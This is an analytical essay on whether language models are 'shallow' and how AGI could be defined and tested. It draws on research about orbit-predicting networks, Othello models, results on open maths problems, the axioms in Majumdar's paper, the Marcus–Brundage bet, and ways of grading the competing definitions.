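The machine would run out of replies after an hour. Block points out that people can't keep talking for ever either, because they die. This seems a little evasive, since a person who dies could otherwise have kept talking, while the machine has no replies left. He grants that people probably have an unlimited capacity in some idealised sense, but argues that one can't describe the idealisation without talking about mental mechanisms.

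Block thinks a machine could be intelligent without thinking as we do. If we met Martians who behaved like us but processed information very differently, he says, it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He rules out only one way of producing sensible replies, which is looking them up, so he avoids the mechanistic chauvinism that Millière and Rathkopf criticise. But he can't say much about what the look-up machine lacks, beyond a kind of "richness" that perhaps has to do with general principles for learning and solving problems. Yudkowsky and Soares's term "mental gears" is hardly more specific.

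Language models are not look-up machines of this sort. To store one reply to each of Block's 10¹⁵ sentences, GPT-3 would have had to fit more than 5,000 replies into each of its weights, and that counts only replies to the first sentence of a conversation. So a model has to build most of its replies from parts it reuses. The more serious version of the complaint is that these parts are too many and too narrow. A model with a limited stock of narrow parts will have gaps, and a tester can find them by changing the problem. So in real machines, a difference in process should usually lead to a difference in behaviour eventually. Block's argument mainly shows that no fixed set of tests is guaranteed to find it.

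### General intelligence as a particular mechanism

Burnell and colleagues would have to count Block's machine as generally intelligent if it could take their tests, because they judge a system by what it accomplishes. Keeping the questions secret wouldn't change this, since the machine's list would include those questions too. But they have a decent reason to ignore how a system produces its answers, since they expect AI systems to have cognitive processes that people lack.

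Ruthenis takes the opposite view in the 2023 essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, arguing that general intelligence is a distinct mechanism that a system either has or doesn't. Ruthenis calls this mechanism a "heuristics generator". In an unfamiliar environment, it quickly works out rules for doing well, without much trial and error. A system without it can only apply rules it already has.

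Ruthenis thinks minds may be divided in the same way as computers. A computer that meets a fairly simple condition, called Turing completeness, can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A computer that falls just short of the condition cannot, no matter how fast it is.

On this view, the models of 2023 lacked the mechanism, although they could do things that look a lot like learning. Suppose someone tells a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj. The model answers 2, though it has almost certainly never seen that word used as a variable. Ruthenis suggests that it has a stored module for equations, with a blank for the variable's name, and fills in the blank. More abstract modules have bigger blanks, such as one for the kind of equation or for the historical figure whose style the model should imitate. A model with enough of these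 modules can handle nearly any request, but it is still adapting in ways that its training prepared, because only training can add a new module.

A commenter on the essay points out that the analogy could support the opposite conclusion. Even some extremely simple systems are Turing complete. If minds are similar, networks from the 1990s may already have crossed the threshold, and everything since then has been a matter of degree. The commenter also notes that engineers found separate ways to do logic, planning, strategic games and art, all of which people once thought required some core of generality.

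Ruthenis replies that without such a core, the world would be much harder for us to understand. Octopuses would often reach their goals through actions that made no sense to us, whereas in fact we can always work out what an animal is doing and why. This is only weak evidence that people have a very broad ability, because if an octopus did something clever that we couldn't follow, we would probably attribute it to chance.

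This definition does well on two of the three demands. It counts ordinary people as general, and it should remain valid even if developers train for it, since a developer who produced the mechanism would have produced general intelligence. But it excludes the chatbots of 2025 only if they lacked the mechanism, and Ruthenis admits that this is very hard to verify from outside. A system might have a weak version that it rarely uses, just as people don't reason generally when they aren't concentrating. It would then behave almost exactly like a system without the mechanism. Ruthenis wanted tools for inspecting a system's internals, but thought nobody had good enough ones.

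### What researchers could look for inside

Researchers can test for a general mechanism by disabling parts of a model's network, because they can switch off any part by setting its output to zero. If the model works out unfamiliar problems in law, geometry and cookery with the same mechanism, disabling that mechanism should damage all three abilities. If it has a separate stock of patterns for each subject, researchers should be able to damage one ability without affecting the others.

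The test needs a control, because switching off the part of a model that recognises words would ruin its answers in law, geometry and cookery, but would show only that it reads all its questions in the same way. So the damaged model should still be able to answer familiar questions in those subjects, such as how long to boil an egg. Ruthenis's account predicts this pattern, because a model could still use its stored solutions after losing the ability to work out new ones.

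*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) challenges the common belief that networks organise their knowledge better as they get larger. Its hypothesis is that ordinary training tends to leave a network's knowledge "fractured" and "entangled". Knowledge is fractured if the network handles what should be one idea with several disconnected pieces that partly duplicate each other. It is entangled if those pieces get mixed up with pieces of other ideas, so that abilities that should be independent interfere with one another.

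Suppose researchers switch off whatever a model uses to add prices, then test it on dates and spelling. The results should depend on how the model is organised:

| What the model contains | Adding prices | Adding up days between dates | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism for all addition | Fails | Fails | Unaffected |
| A separate mechanism for each use | Fails | Unaffected | Unaffected |
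| Fractured and entangled pieces | Fails | Unaffected | Gets worse |

Two abilities suffer in the first row and two in the last, so a researcher who only counted the damaged abilities could mistake a mix of unrelated functions for a general mechanism. It also matters which abilities suffer together, because a deep mechanism should serve tasks that require the same idea, even if those tasks look different.

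The hypothesis would explain why a model can seem to understand something in one setting and not in another, as when GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme and then broke it. But other explanations, including carelessness, would also fit, so examples like this are only weak evidence about how the model works internally.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Astronomy offers a good example of shallow and deep ways to reach the same answer. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also applies to things Kepler's ellipses don't describe, such as tides and falling apples.

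Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network would discover Newton's laws. They trained a network of 109 million weights, with the same general design as a language model, to predict the planets' positions in ten million simulated solar systems. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

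They then trained the network a little more, this time to state the force on each planet. For the planets of our solar system, they showed it the right answer at 1% of the points along the orbits. That should have been enough for a network that had been using Newton's law all along, but this network's answers for the other points were poor.

In a larger version with 10,000 simulated systems, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of the network's answers and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three didn't include distance. As a check, they repeated the procedure with a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and the program found Newton's law all five times.

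Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal rules of thumb and behaved as if each sample had its own law of gravity. The five formulas may make the network look stranger than it was. All the samples came from the same network, and a program that has to find a formula for bad answers will probably find a different bad formula each time. The main result doesn't depend on these formulas. The network could predict orbits almost perfectly, but this barely helped it answer a closely related question.

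The researchers also ran a small test on three commercial language models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given a planet's position relative to the sun at 450 moments, and the force on the planet at ten of them. It had to supply the missing forces, but the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces. Since the masses never changed, a model that thought of Newton's law of gravity could have worked out every missing number from a single known one. Most of the answers were poor. These models had surely read Newton's law thousands of times, so this looks like the car wash question, where models had the relevant knowledge and didn't use it. It would be useful to know how many physics students would have thought of gravity, but none were given the test.

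### A network that did find the force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit network's failure to the way its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the network a separate symbol for each one. At the start of training, the network had no information about which symbols stood for neighbouring places. By the end it represented this only roughly, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without an accurate representation of distance, a network is unlikely to discover a law that depends on it.

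So Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as plain numbers. They also added small random errors during training, which taught the networks to recover from their own mistakes. Then they varied how many past positions a network could see, and checked how accurately they could read the force on the planet and the shape of the ellipse from the network's internal activity.

| Past positions the network could see | Accuracy for the force | Accuracy for the ellipse |
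|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, when it was given a long history of positions, but it arrived at Newton's gravitational force when it was given only two.

This shows that such networks can represent the force, but the set-up gave them a good deal of help. For short time steps, Newton's laws imply that

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

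A network that is given the last two positions has every term on the right side of the equation except the acceleration, which depends on the force. It can't predict the next position accurately without computing something equivalent to the force, so the researchers had left it more or less nothing else to learn. They had to know the answer to set this up and to know what to look for inside the network. They also measured something different from what Vafa and colleagues measured. The force can be read from their network's activity, but that doesn't show that the network would apply it to a new task.

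The network that learned ellipses made better long-range predictions than the one that learned forces, and an ellipse is a single compact rule. Unreliability and reliance on many unrelated patterns would therefore be odd reasons to call that network shallow. Newton's law is deeper in that it also works for many problems unrelated to orbits. This suggests a reasonable meaning for "deeper mental gears", in which one mechanism is deeper than another if it does the same work and also serves more kinds of task. A researcher could apply that definition to a model without assuming that the model must think like a person.

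### Othello, and larger models

Vafa and colleagues ran experiments with the board game Othello that fit this meaning, and the results are more mixed. They trained networks on records of millions of games until nearly every move the networks produced was legal. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and a network that tracks the board should treat those sequences alike.

To test this, the researchers gave each position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and taught the network the labels for 100 examples. They then checked whether it gave the same label to other sequences that led to the same position. A transformer, the type of network used for language models, scored 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A copy with no training on Othello scored 0.71, so training on millions of games hadn't made the network any more likely to treat sequences that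 led to the same position alike.

When the researchers trained a network to reproduce the whole board, the board it produced was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network seems to have kept track of just enough to predict the next move.

Yet learning to predict moves helped the transformer answer other questions about the board, even if what it learned fell short of a full picture of it. After further training, the transformer could tell which player had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a copy trained from scratch. It also did better on two other new tasks.

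The orbit and Othello networks were small, and each was trained on only one subject. Evidence about larger language models is also mixed. Vafa and colleagues cite research by Nikankin and others, who examined the internals of models that do arithmetic and found a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single method. They also cite experiments in which language models inferred a fact from hints scattered across their training data and then used it in new tasks. Liu and colleagues mention that researchers have found a rough map of the world in a language model's internal numbers. Finding the map doesn't prove that the model uses it.

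Krishnan compares language models to the ancient astronomers who explained the planets' movements by adding circles, called epicycles, to other circles. Their predictions were very good, but their theory was wrong. Many different programs can produce the same pattern, so a model that learns only from examples may learn one that fits them but is wrong. But a model that reasons before it answers can detect and correct a wrong pattern, and he thinks models have tentatively begun to develop something that looks like real understanding.

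### Using an insight and finding one

People who can't inspect a model's internals can look for ideas that the model couldn't have stored. At the 2000 world chess championship, Vladimir Kramnik played an old opening, the Berlin Defence, against Garry Kasparov, who never managed to beat it. Other strong players soon adopted it. Most of them would never have thought of relying on it, but they could play it well once they had seen it.

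Chess has at least 10¹²⁰ possible games, so nobody can search through them all. Players depend on insights that let them ignore nearly every possible move, and using such an insight is far easier than finding it. For example, the Go program AlphaGo Zero found its strategies by playing millions of games against itself over several days. Once trained, it could win a game with a tiny fraction of that computation, because it only had to apply what it had found.

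A critic could say that language models are like AlphaGo Zero after its training, except that people found most of the insights. A model might then be excellent at any problem if the necessary insight already exists, and of little help otherwise. It would be fair to call such a model "shallow", and this limit would explain why it seems brilliant to someone doing ordinary work but useless to someone stuck on a really new problem.

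Testers can't easily tell from a model's answer how the model produced it. A model that solves a hard problem may have remembered the solution, remembered an insight from a similar problem, or found the insight itself. The solution looks the same in all three cases. Testers can keep their questions secret, but they can't rule out that someone solved a very similar problem on an obscure web forum twenty years ago. Ruthenis makes the same point about games. If a model plays a newly invented game well, the game may be close to two others it can already play. Founding a new field of science would be convincing evidence that a model can find new insights, but hardly any human could pass that test either.

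Randomly generated games could make it harder for a model to reuse an existing insight. The rules would need to be regular enough for a player to learn from experience, but unlike those of any game people play. The model would have to decide whether the first player can force a win from a given position. Strategies from chess or Go would be useless, so the model would have to find its own. The games in ARC-AGI-3 partly met this standard, but they rely on familiar ideas such as objects and pursuit, and the programs Astra wrote to predict the guards' patrols used no new ideas.

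Astra's programs do weaken one argument that models can't find insights, which is that a model's weights stay fixed after training, so it can't do anything like AlphaGo Zero's practice. But a model that writes notes to itself can try things out, record what worked and build on it. Fixed weights don't rule out finding an insight this way, though it may take a lot of time and computation.

We also judge the insights of people and models by different standards. A child who notices that 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 give the same answer has had a real insight, though millions of people had it first. We credit her because we know roughly what she has been taught. A model is trained on so much text that we can almost never be sure an idea was new to it, so we tend to credit it only for ideas that are new to everyone, which very few people have ever had.

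### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems avoid at least one of these difficulties, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of such problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures progress in AI, tested GPT-6 Astra on 68 that were still open. In the run with a fixed budget, Astra solved two.

The model solved two of 68 problems that professional mathematicians had left unsolved. That is about 3%, a low rate for a model that scored nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but most people would solve none of these problems in a lifetime. Even two solutions are hard to reconcile with the view that models can only repeat their training data. In 2023, Ruthenis could still support that view by pointing out that language models had produced no scientific breakthroughs and that their ideas felt "stale".

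However, the two solutions don't establish that Astra found a new insight. Some of Erdős's problems are open because they are very hard, and others because few people have seriously tried them. A patient worker who knows every standard technique might solve one of the neglected problems by trying each in turn. Mathematicians also do this and publish the results. An expert would have to read the two proofs to judge whether they contain a new idea.

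In October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger body of work in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which presented 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model that had produced its proposed proof about fluid flow. They include a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before. OpenAI acknowledged that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians need to check them before all 722 manuscripts can be counted as established theorems.

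A Lean proof is excellent evidence that a result is correct, provided that the Lean statement means the same as the manuscript's claim. It doesn't show whether the result is interesting or the method is new. We also can't compare the total with Epoch's figure. Epoch chose its 68 problems and counted the failures, but we can't calculate a success rate from a collection of successes without knowing how many problems the model attempted. And because the model is unreleased, the manuscripts provide little evidence about the chatbots that people have used and found shallow.

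Originality is hard to score, according to Burnell and colleagues, because researchers commonly require a creative product to be good as well as new. Judgements of quality are subjective and vary between fields, especially when the product is unlike anything before it. Burnell and colleagues would instead test some of the abilities behind creativity, such as switching between ways of thinking and producing many different ideas. That is more practical, but a model could produce many different ideas without having any good ones.

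Mathematicians recognise an insight by whether other people start to use it, which could take years to find out. If somebody used a method from one of the 722 manuscripts to solve an unrelated problem, this would be strong evidence that the model had found something deep, in much the same sense that Newton's law was deeper than Kepler's ellipses.

There may be a quicker way. A developer could remove every trace of a useful mathematical technique from the training data, train a model on what was left, and give it problems that the technique makes easy. If the model came up with the technique, we would know that it had found the insight itself rather than learned it from the data, even though people had known it for centuries. The experiment would be expensive with a large model, and the developer would find it hard to be certain that no trace was left. But it would judge the model as we judge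 the child with her sums, by asking only whether the idea was new to her.

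## Which people, which tasks and which system

Two people could accept the same tests of shallowness and still disagree about whether a system is AGI. One might compare it with university graduates and the other with adults in general. They might give it different tasks, or one might test the model alone while the other lets it use a search engine and a file of notes. An exact definition has to specify the people, the tasks and the system, but the impression that models are shallow leaves all three open. For example, someone who says a chatbot is shallower than "a person" rarely has a particular person in mind.

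### Choosing the people

Hendrycks and colleagues compare systems with a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues would instead recruit a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. They want a broad sample, but they set this minimum because they also want to know how a system will do in real situations, which often require knowledge people get from schooling. Mollick and Ngo compare systems with experts.

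To see how much this choice matters, suppose 100 adults who finished secondary school take a reasoning test. Thirty of them also have degrees, and the three highest scorers are leading professionals in a field that depends on this kind of reasoning.

| Score | Under 40 | 40–49 | 50–59 | 60–69 | 70–79 | 80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 adults | 15 | 24 | 27 | 21 | 10 | 3 |
| The 30 with degrees | 1 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 2 |

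A system that scores 60 beats 66 of the 100 adults, which puts it well above their median. But it beats only 12 of the 30 graduates and none of the three professionals. Whether it has reached human level therefore depends on which humans it is compared with.

The broadest group of people seems the right comparison for judging whether a system is shallow. Even Burnell and colleagues' sample leaves out people who left school early, yet we wouldn't call a farmer shallow because he left school at fourteen. Their reason for the restriction is sensible, but it concerns how useful a system will be rather than whether it is shallow.

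Comparing a system with top professionals causes a different problem, because comparing it with the best lawyers at law and the best composers at music means comparing it with a team. In Burnell and colleagues' most demanding profile, a system is at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. On the assumptions used earlier, under which one person in eleven beats the median on everything, only about one person in 100,000 would fit that profile.

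Two people can compare a system with the same group of humans and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines a common argument that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a well-educated adult, but they require a system to match that adult across the whole range of abilities. GPT-5 passes the first test if someone picks suitable tasks, but it fails the second.

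### Choosing the tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines AGI mathematically, and only relative to a chosen set of tasks, the probability that each task will come up, a way of scoring, and limits on resources such as computing, time and practice. To count as AGI, a system must satisfy nine axioms, most of which allow a small share of failures.

| Axiom | What the system must do |
|---|---|
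| Breadth | Reach a pass mark on nearly all the tasks |
| Adaptivity | Reach a pass mark after limited practice at a task |
| Transfer | Do better on new tasks than a copy without its experience of other tasks |
| Compositionality | Do two tasks in combination if it can do each one, without vastly more resources |
| Robustness | Lose little when a tester changes a task in permitted ways |
| Autonomy | Pursue general goals without special reprogramming |
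| Tool use | Score higher with outside tools than without them |
| Calibration | State a confidence that matches how often it succeeds |
| Constraints | Succeed without breaking the rules |

The list covers several of the complaints about shallowness, including failing when a task changes slightly and learning slowly. Oddly, a system that scored 100% without tools would fail the tool-use axiom, because tools couldn't raise its score.

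Majumdar's first theorem is that a system can be AGI relative to one mix of tasks but not another. His proof puts all the probability on a task the system does well, and then all of it on a task the system does badly. A more realistic example gives the same result. Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of programming tasks and 60% of editing tasks, and the pass mark is 80%. In an office where four-fifths of the work is programming, it succeeds 88% of the time and passes. In an office where four-fifths of the work is editing, it succeeds 67% of the time and fails.

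The axioms don't require the tasks to be varied, so a chess program could satisfy the breadth axiom if every task were a game of chess. The choice of tasks therefore determines how much generality the definition requires.

Majumdar's mathematics doesn't fully support some of his other conclusions. He writes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status, but his theorem requires a change larger than the share of failures the definition allows. If the definition allows 10% and the system fails at 2%, someone would have to replace more than 8% of the tasks with ones it can't do. Only a system right at the pass mark would fail after a tiny change, as with any test that has a pass mark.

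His theorem against universal robustness contains a small error. According to the theorem, the robustness axiom fails if a permitted change causes failures on any share of the tasks, however small. But the axiom can allow some failures. If it allows failures on 5% of the tasks and the change causes failures on 1%, the system still passes.

Majumdar also gives a formula for transfer. Suppose a system adapts to n practice tasks drawn at random, and I measures how much the adapted system reveals about which tasks they were. If scores run from 0 to 1, the expected gap between the system's average on the practice tasks and its average on all tasks is at most √(2I/n). If n is 1,000 and I is 5, the expected gap is at most 0.1. Majumdar concludes that when I is small, good results can't show that a system will do well more broadly. The formula implies nearly the reverse, since a smaller I lowers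 the limit on the expected gap.

A hostile tester who can choose the mix of tasks after seeing the scores would give the system only its worst task, so the system's guaranteed average is its lowest score. No person would count as general under that rule either. A definition should therefore fix the mix of tasks before anyone sees the results.

### Whether AGI is undecidable

Majumdar claims that no procedure can reliably certify AGI. He relies on a theorem that H. G. Rice published in 1953. Under this theorem, no program can always tell from a program's code whether that program behaves in a certain way, unless the answer is the same for all programs. So no program could always tell from an agent's code whether the agent satisfies the axioms. An agent couldn't either, which Majumdar takes as a problem for AI systems that are supposed to certify their own improvements.

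This is hardly a problem for a definition that relies on sampling. Engineers likewise test software even though Rice's theorem rules out a program that finds every bug in every program. The tester draws tasks at random from the chosen mix, gives them to one system, and accepts a small chance of error, so she doesn't need to read any code or judge every possible agent. Suppose the definition requires success on 90% of tasks, and the system succeeds on 930 out of 1,000. Its true success rate is then between about 91% and 95%, with 95% confidence, so it very probably passes. If it had succeeded on 905, she would have to run more tasks or leave the result undecided.

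The theorem may not apply to a realistic definition. Majumdar's budget limits the time for each task. If the list of tasks is also finite, a tester could in principle run the system on all of them and find out whether it meets the definition.

Another of his theorems is that no rule for judging a finite sample gives reliable verdicts for every possible mix of tasks. This matters in borderline cases, because no practical sample could distinguish a failure rate of 10% from one of 10.001%. It matters much less to a tester who has already fixed the mix and can leave close calls undecided.

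Deciding where the tasks should come from is harder in practice. If testers sample what people ask chatbots today, they will miss whatever people have given up asking. For example, someone who has seen a model design a joyless course may not request another. Sampling paid work would miss most of what friends and neighbours do for one another. To investigate the impression of shallowness, testers could sample requests that people made to capable colleagues they knew were human, because nobody would have tailored those requests to a model's strengths or weaknesses.

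### The model or everything around it

Burnell and colleagues think testers should evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, the parts may be hard to separate, and testing the model alone wouldn't show how the product behaves. The human brain also has parts with different functions, and we don't test them separately before calling a person intelligent.

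They acknowledge that a model's intelligence then depends, awkwardly, on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Astra, for example, scores either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. Still, most people who call ChatGPT shallow have only ever used the whole product, so a test of their impression should use the whole product too.

Some tools change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures what the system remembers. Burnell and colleagues would at least give people the same tools. That makes the comparison fair, but if everyone can look up the date of a battle, nearly everyone will get it right, and the test will show little about anyone's knowledge of history. Testers have to decide which tools to allow for each ability.

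A person can also become part of the system without anyone noticing. Mollick's model fixed the faults in its literature course within minutes, but only after he had found them. A grader who saw only the final version would be grading both Mollick's work and the model's. A definition should specify how much prompting and correction it allows, or two graders could give the same work very different scores.

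The definition should also specify which model is being assessed, because several of a company's models may contribute to the same result. According to the AGI Society, the unreleased model produced the proposed proof about fluid flow, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it.

A reasonable rule would be to fix one configuration before the test and use it for every task. A collection of specialised programs could then count as one system, as long as software decides which program to use. If an engineer makes that decision, the engineer's judgement contributes to the score.

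### When critics change the test

The title of Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* sums up the charge that critics change their standard as AI improves. For a while, the choice of definition also mattered legally. Under an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have had to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. The panel would have needed a definition that neither company could say was chosen to suit the result.

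Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in a Nature commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that hypotheses which "retreat before each new success" amount to "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". These quotations come from a page of excerpts from the article.

But critics are sometimes right to replace a test that failed to measure what they were interested in. Chess was one such test, because, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes, a champion program may lack the general intelligence even to play checkers. The imitation game was another, because it rewarded tone and style.

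If a critic builds a test only from tasks that models still get wrong, the choice of tasks can by itself create a gap between models and people. Suppose a model and a person each fail 5% of the same 10,000 tasks, and their failures are unrelated. If the critic uses the 500 tasks that the model failed as a test of general intelligence, the model scores 0% and the person scores about 95%. Using the 500 tasks that the person failed would give the opposite result.

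A collection of a language model's failures can help developers fix them, but it is evidence about general ability only if someone has searched just as hard for people's failures.

This objection partly applies to ARC Prize's changes. The signs of ARC data in a model's training were a good reason to replace the puzzles, but the foundation also had a strong incentive to release games that the best models would fail. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* praises an earlier change, from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, for being public and clearly labelled, but criticizes it because scores on the two versions aren't comparable. The paper's general standard, which seems right, is to set the threshold in advance, record any changes, and apply them only to future results.

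Supporters of a system can also change the standard, by choosing the tasks after seeing what the system does well. They may reply that a demanding definition excludes systems that already do most of what an educated adult is paid to do. That may be a good argument for a different definition, but they should make it openly instead of just switching to an easier one.

### Ten tasks fixed in advance

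Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, did commit in advance. They bet on whether AI systems will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and a panel of judges will decide. If so, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The uneven stakes reflect how confident Brundage was.

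Many people can do four of the tasks reasonably well: following a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing a short biography without making things up, and picking up a new video game. Three need professional skills: writing a legal brief without invented cases, writing a long program without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The last three are writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

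The pass mark is eight, so a system that managed all of the first seven tasks would still need one of the last three. A reader of Marcus and Brundage's post objected that hardly anybody can do those. The list combines two standards that would be better kept apart. They come from two earlier essays by Marcus, one proposing criteria for AGI and the other criteria for matching leading humans.

Early in 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Yet on a related question they gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030. They presumably expected the prize-winning tasks, or the early deadline, to decide the bet.

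When Huang announced that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied by pointing to these same tasks, according to the AGI Society, so he hadn't changed his standard. But a system that did seven of the tasks would be more versatile than almost anyone alive, and Brundage would still lose the bet. Failing the test is therefore poor evidence that a system is shallow.

### Astra and the other proposed tests

The AGI Society compares Astra with a much longer list of tests. One is the Lovelace Test, which a system passes if it creates something its designers can't explain from how they built it. Another, by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, uses automatically generated environments and adjusts to systems that work at different speeds. The list also includes tests involving employment, household robots and old video games.

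Astra's impressive results include 97.6% on the hardest tier of a test of research-level mathematics. But the Society notes that nobody has directly tested it on some of the other abilities researchers have proposed. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the table has only evidence from earlier GPT models, labelled as such. That evidence may not apply to Astra, because imitation game results varied widely between OpenAI's models and depended on whether they had a persona.

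A complete table wouldn't settle the matter either. If none of the tests measures what users find missing in a chatbot, a system could pass most of them and still lack it.

### Grading the definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* grades definitions according to how well they would let the public decide whether a system is AGI. It asks:

- whether competent judges could turn the definition into a test and agree on the result;
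- whether it requires breadth, over areas that nobody can adjust after seeing the results;
- whether it states what role, if any, autonomy plays;
- whether it specifies the people or standard for comparison;
- whether its threshold keeps the same meaning over time;
- who wrote it, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies the result, and who may revise it.

Every criterion except the last gets a grade of high, partial or low. The last gets only a written description, because an author profiting from a definition doesn't make it wrong.

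| Definition | Testable | Broad | Autonomy | Comparison | Stable | Were the systems of 2024–25 AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if one accepts the tasks |
| Does most paid work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| *Levels of AGI* (Google DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "Emerging" |
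| Matches a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Learns new tasks efficiently (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

Another position is that there should be no threshold. It gets a low grade for testability, and the other grades don't apply.

The only definition under which AGI had arrived by then has the worst grades. This is a fair reason to distrust claims that it had arrived, though a stricter definition isn't necessarily more accurate. The verdicts are also out of date. For instance, the one based on Chollet's work relied on ARC-AGI-2 scores that commercial models have since far surpassed.

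One person chose the definitions, devised the criteria and assigned all the grades, and the paper acknowledges that independent graders still need to try the method. They might well disagree about the high testability grade that Chollet's definition gets because of the ARC puzzles. Nobody can calculate the definition's formula, and the puzzles test only a small part of what it covers.

The grades also leave out what matters most to someone who finds language models shallow, which is whether the definition measures anything related to that impression.

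### The case against a single definition

Soares and Yudkowsky usually avoid the terms "human-level" and "artificial general intelligence", and prefer to spell out the particular idea when they need it. They write in *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* that someone who calls AI generally intelligent might mean that it has whatever abilities led to human civilisation, or only that people now argue seriously about whether humans or AIs are smarter. They point out that there was no exact day on which programs began to play chess at a human level, but they had clearly reached that level by the time they could crush the world champion.

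They mostly write about "smarter-than-human" AI, which has to be clearly better overall than the smartest individual people at solving problems and working out what is true. People can more easily agree that a system has passed that mark than that it has passed the average person. The high bar suits their argument about the dangers of much more powerful systems, but it doesn't help a user identify what today's systems lack. Their definition also requires the "spark of generality" that separates humans from chimpanzees, a term that is unclear in the same ways as "general intelligence".

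The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more practical objection. They wrote *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025) after the release of OpenAI's o3 renewed the debate about whether AGI had arrived. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes them as calling it "seductive but misguided" to treat AGI as a milestone on the way to transformative AI. They argue that AGI isn't a clear threshold that anyone could act on, and that AI's effects will depend on how it spreads over a long time, not on a sudden breakthrough.

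This is a good reason not to plan an economy around the day AGI arrives. It is a weaker objection to a definition meant to explain why language models seem shallow, because an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't predict economic effects. A threshold can also be useful even if nothing dramatic happens when it is crossed. The law needs an age of adulthood, for example, even though people mature gradually.

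Their objection suggests that a yes-or-no definition may be the wrong goal. Someone choosing a model for a job would learn more from a list showing which tasks it does worse than people, and by how much.

### The case that human-level AI already exists

Chen and colleagues, two of whom are philosophers, conclude that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems with general intelligence (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They assume that people have general intelligence and ask what else would count as evidence of it. They don't require superintelligence, and they think many features of human thought aren't necessary for general intelligence.

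Chen and colleagues look for three levels of evidence, according to Johnson's account for the University of California. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal results at olympiads, solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues say the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that few people ever reach the third.

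This argument respects the first demand on a definition, because it doesn't require a machine to do more than people can. It also puts the burden on sceptics to say what is missing. Saying that a system still feels shallow is a weak reply when it has won an olympiad medal and can discuss law, medicine and cookery.

The weakness is in using the levels as evidence. Johnson argues that Chen and colleagues evaluate machines the way we evaluate people, but that inferences from one ability to another that work for people often fail for models. Chen and colleagues can answer that they rely on results from many fields, which are much stronger evidence than a single result. That is true, but strong results across them still don't show how a model handles a small change to a problem or whether it learns anything from a month's work on a project.

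*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to Chen and colleagues' article, objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and expresses doubts about the question itself. The slip matters because AGI has acquired other meanings. A system might be generally intelligent in the sense that an ordinary person is and still, like that person, fall short of the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

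Chen and colleagues also say that general intelligence in people comes in degrees. If it does in machines too, a model could have general intelligence, as they claim, and still have less depth than most people, as users complain. A child, for example, has general intelligence but usually less depth than an adult.
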